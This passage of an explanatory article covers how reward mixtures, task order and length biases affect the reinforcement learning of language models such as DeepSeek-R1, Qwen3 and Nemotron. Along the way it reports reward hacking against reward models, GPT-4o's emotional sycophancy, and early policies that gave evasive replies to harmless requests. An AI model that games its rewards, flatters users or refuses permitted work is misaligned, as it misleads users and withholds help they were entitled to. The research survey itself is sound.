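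This reward also probably would not have prevented the problem with GPT-4o. When the pressure came from a user's emotional investment in an opinion, the trained Llama model did no better than the original. Much of the behaviour OpenAI described was emotional, such as validating doubts and fuelling anger.

### Chat rewards alongside mathematics and code

A preference reward can raise a model's chat scores while making it worse at something else. DeepSeek saw this in 2025 while training R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a last stage of reinforcement learning with 1,700 steps. Rules scored the answers to mathematics, code and logic problems, and learned reward models scored the answers to general requests. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 steps because it had found that training on them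 for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy earns a higher score by exploiting the reward model's flaws.

DeepSeek's evidence is a training run in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. The helpfulness reward model had learned from 66,000 pairs of responses, all to requests that didn't involve hard reasoning, so its training data didn't cover contest programming. The appendix on reward hacking includes no matching run without the preference reward, so the decline might have had another cause, such as the choice of prompts. DeepSeek also doesn't report results for stopping at other points, so 400 steps may not be the best number.

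The last stage, which used preference rewards only at its end, improved both chat and reasoning. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and the score on Arena Hard from 75.6 to 92.3. Accuracy on AIME rose only slightly, from 78.1% to 79.8%, but the model's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. These results come from the whole stage, including 1,300 steps before the preference rewards began, so they don't show what the preference rewards did alone.

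The last training stage of Alibaba's Qwen3, released the same year, covers more than 20 tasks. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists three kinds of reward for this stage: rules, a language model that compares a response with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. The stage followed reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and then supervised training to add a mode without written reasoning. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's scores after each of these stages, with written reasoning turned on.

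| Test | After reasoning stage | After adding the second mode | After general stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (Arena Hard) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Using software tools (Alibaba's own test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Rejecting false premises (Alibaba's own test) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
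| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

Alibaba suspects that training on a wider range of tasks compromised the model's ability to solve hard problems, and says it accepted this for versatility. The general stage can't explain most of the loss in mathematics, because 1.9 of the 2.4 points lost on AIME were lost before that stage started. The remaining half point is about a seventh of one question on the 30-question test. The evidence against the general stage is stronger for programming, where it took 1.5 of the 2.7 points lost. When the model answers without written reasoning, the general stage raised its AIME score from 28.5 to 31.0 and hardly changed its programming score, so any damage was specific to long reasoning.

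DeepSeek kept its rule-based rewards for mathematics and code in the last stage. Alibaba's list of target abilities for its general stage doesn't include competition mathematics or programming. This difference may be why R1's programming improved and Qwen3's declined, but the two models also differ in size, data and earlier training. Neither company changed the mixture of rewards while holding everything else fixed.

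### Training on tasks together or in turn

A developer can train on one task after another, so that no update adds rewards from different tasks. Each task's reward scale then no longer affects the others within an update, but later training can undo what the policy learned earlier.

Write $J_A$ for the average score on task A, $g_A$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the size of a small training step. To a first approximation, the score on A changes by

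$$\Delta J_A \approx \eta\, g_A \cdot g_B \quad \text{when training on B alone},$$

$$\Delta J_A \approx \eta\,\big(\lVert g_A \rVert^2 + g_A \cdot g_B\big) \quad \text{when training on both}.$$

If the gradients for the two tasks partly oppose each other, $g_A \cdot g_B$ is negative. Suppose it is −0.4 and $\lVert g_A \rVert^2$ is 1. Training on B alone then lowers A by 0.4 for each unit of $\eta$, while training on both raises it by 0.6. But if B's rewards are three times as large and the algorithm doesn't rescale them, joint training lowers A by 0.2. The outcome depends on the order and length of the stages when the tasks are trained in turn, and on the reward scales and task mixture when they are trained jointly.

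Nvidia uses the first method, which it calls Cascade RL. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training starts with human preferences, then moves on to precise instructions, mathematics, code and finally software engineering. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which reports on the successor, calls these stages "remarkably resistant" to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training. The successor also adds a step where the model learns from teachers in several domains, similar to what DeepSeek did when it replaced mixed reinforcement learning with specialists.

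Experiments on smaller models have found measurable forgetting. *CARE-RL* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on precise instructions, then chat, then mathematics. The average score on instructions rose from 28.7 to 38.6 in the first stage, then fell to 36.9 after chat and 36.7 after mathematics, so the model lost 1.9 of the 9.9 points it had gained. Because the scores come from one model at successive points in training, the later stages are the obvious cause. However, the experiment tested only one order of tasks, and losing a fifth of the gain could still count as resistance to forgetting.

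The same paper reports some interference even when the model had no earlier training stage to forget. Training only on mathematics raised the mathematics score from 53.5 to 61.7, but lowered chat from 37.9 to 37.0 and instructions from 28.7 to 27.6. Training only on chat lowered the mathematics score. These losses are small compared with the gain on the trained task, and they are hard to attribute to a faulty combination of rewards because each run used rewards from only one domain.

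Early training can also make later training less effective. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that training on a second domain typically lowers performance on the first, and that training on the first can limit gains on the second, a problem it calls rigidity. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes the effects between domains as asymmetric and dependent on training order. Nvidia trains on chat first and so risks eroding it in later stages. Alibaba's choice to put chat last risks eroding mathematics and code instead.

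Joint training has drawbacks of its own. *One Step, One Lead* (September 2026) compares Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO on four domains at once against copies trained on one domain each. The joint model trailed the specialists clearly in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and by less in code. The runs differ only in their mixture of domains. But if they had equal numbers of steps, the joint model saw fewer prompts from each domain, and some of its deficit would come from less training in each domain rather than from conflict between domains.

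The paper also argues that developers can't diagnose interference by comparing the tasks' gradients at one moment, as in the formula above. Each update changes the parameters, so two tasks whose gradients agree now may conflict after the next one. This makes it hard to predict from a short test which order or mixture of tasks will work.

None of these comparisons shows whether joint or sequential training is better, because the result depends on how well a developer does each. In the puzzle experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, for example, sequential training did better on the weakest task than joint training with plain GRPO, but worse than joint training with their improved sampling and weights.

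### Habits of length and format

Rewards from chat can spread habits other than sycophancy through a whole model. Longer answers and more formatting often win comparisons in chat, and a policy rewarded for them may also write longer, more heavily formatted summaries. A different habit spread this way in Anthropic's early policies, which gave evasive replies to harmless requests that were only remotely sensitive.

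When DeepSeek trained R1, it guarded against length bias by keeping the chosen and rejected responses similar in length across its preference data as a whole. Suppose half the pairs concern advice and the chosen response is 50 words longer, while the other half concern summaries and the chosen response is 50 words shorter. The overall averages match, so preferring long responses in general wouldn't help a reward model fit the data, but the model could still learn to prefer long advice and short summaries. The precaution therefore targets a general preference for length, the kind most likely to spread between tasks. DeepSeek's report doesn't measure how far that preference would have spread without the precaution.

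Longer answers can also raise chat scores, but length alone does not explain R1's success in chat. DeepSeek tested R1 on a version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for length, and showed the judge only the final answer, not its reasoning. In January 2025, R1 also shared first place on the public comparison site Arena in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

The evidence is more direct for the language in which a model reasons. R1 tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language and applied it to every kind of task. DeepSeek tested this reward by training a seven-billion-parameter model with and without it. With the reward, the model kept to one language throughout training. Its mathematics results stayed about the same, but its coding results got slightly worse. DeepSeek kept the reward because it makes the reasoning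 easier for people to read. The effect is small, but the comparison isolates one reward and shows that rewarding a preference about presentation can lower performance on a task where presentation hardly matters.

A developer can also reward the right length directly. Qwen3's general stage rewarded the model for following instructions about length and format, and its score on creative writing with a required length rose from 70.6 to 73.5. Supervised training in the previous stage had raised the score more, from 62.6 to 70.6.

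Rewards can make responses too short as well. In an early version of the sycophancy experiment by Mohsin and colleagues, the policy learned to give brief, noncommittal replies, and their average length fell below 60 tokens by step 400. These replies all scored about the same, so GRPO had almost no differences to learn from. The researchers made several changes to prevent this, including a stronger penalty for drift and a rule that gives no reward to any response under 60 words. The rule makes sense when every question calls for an argument from evidence, but in a reward shared by all tasks it would teach a policy to pad answers that should be short, such as the answer to 12 times 8.
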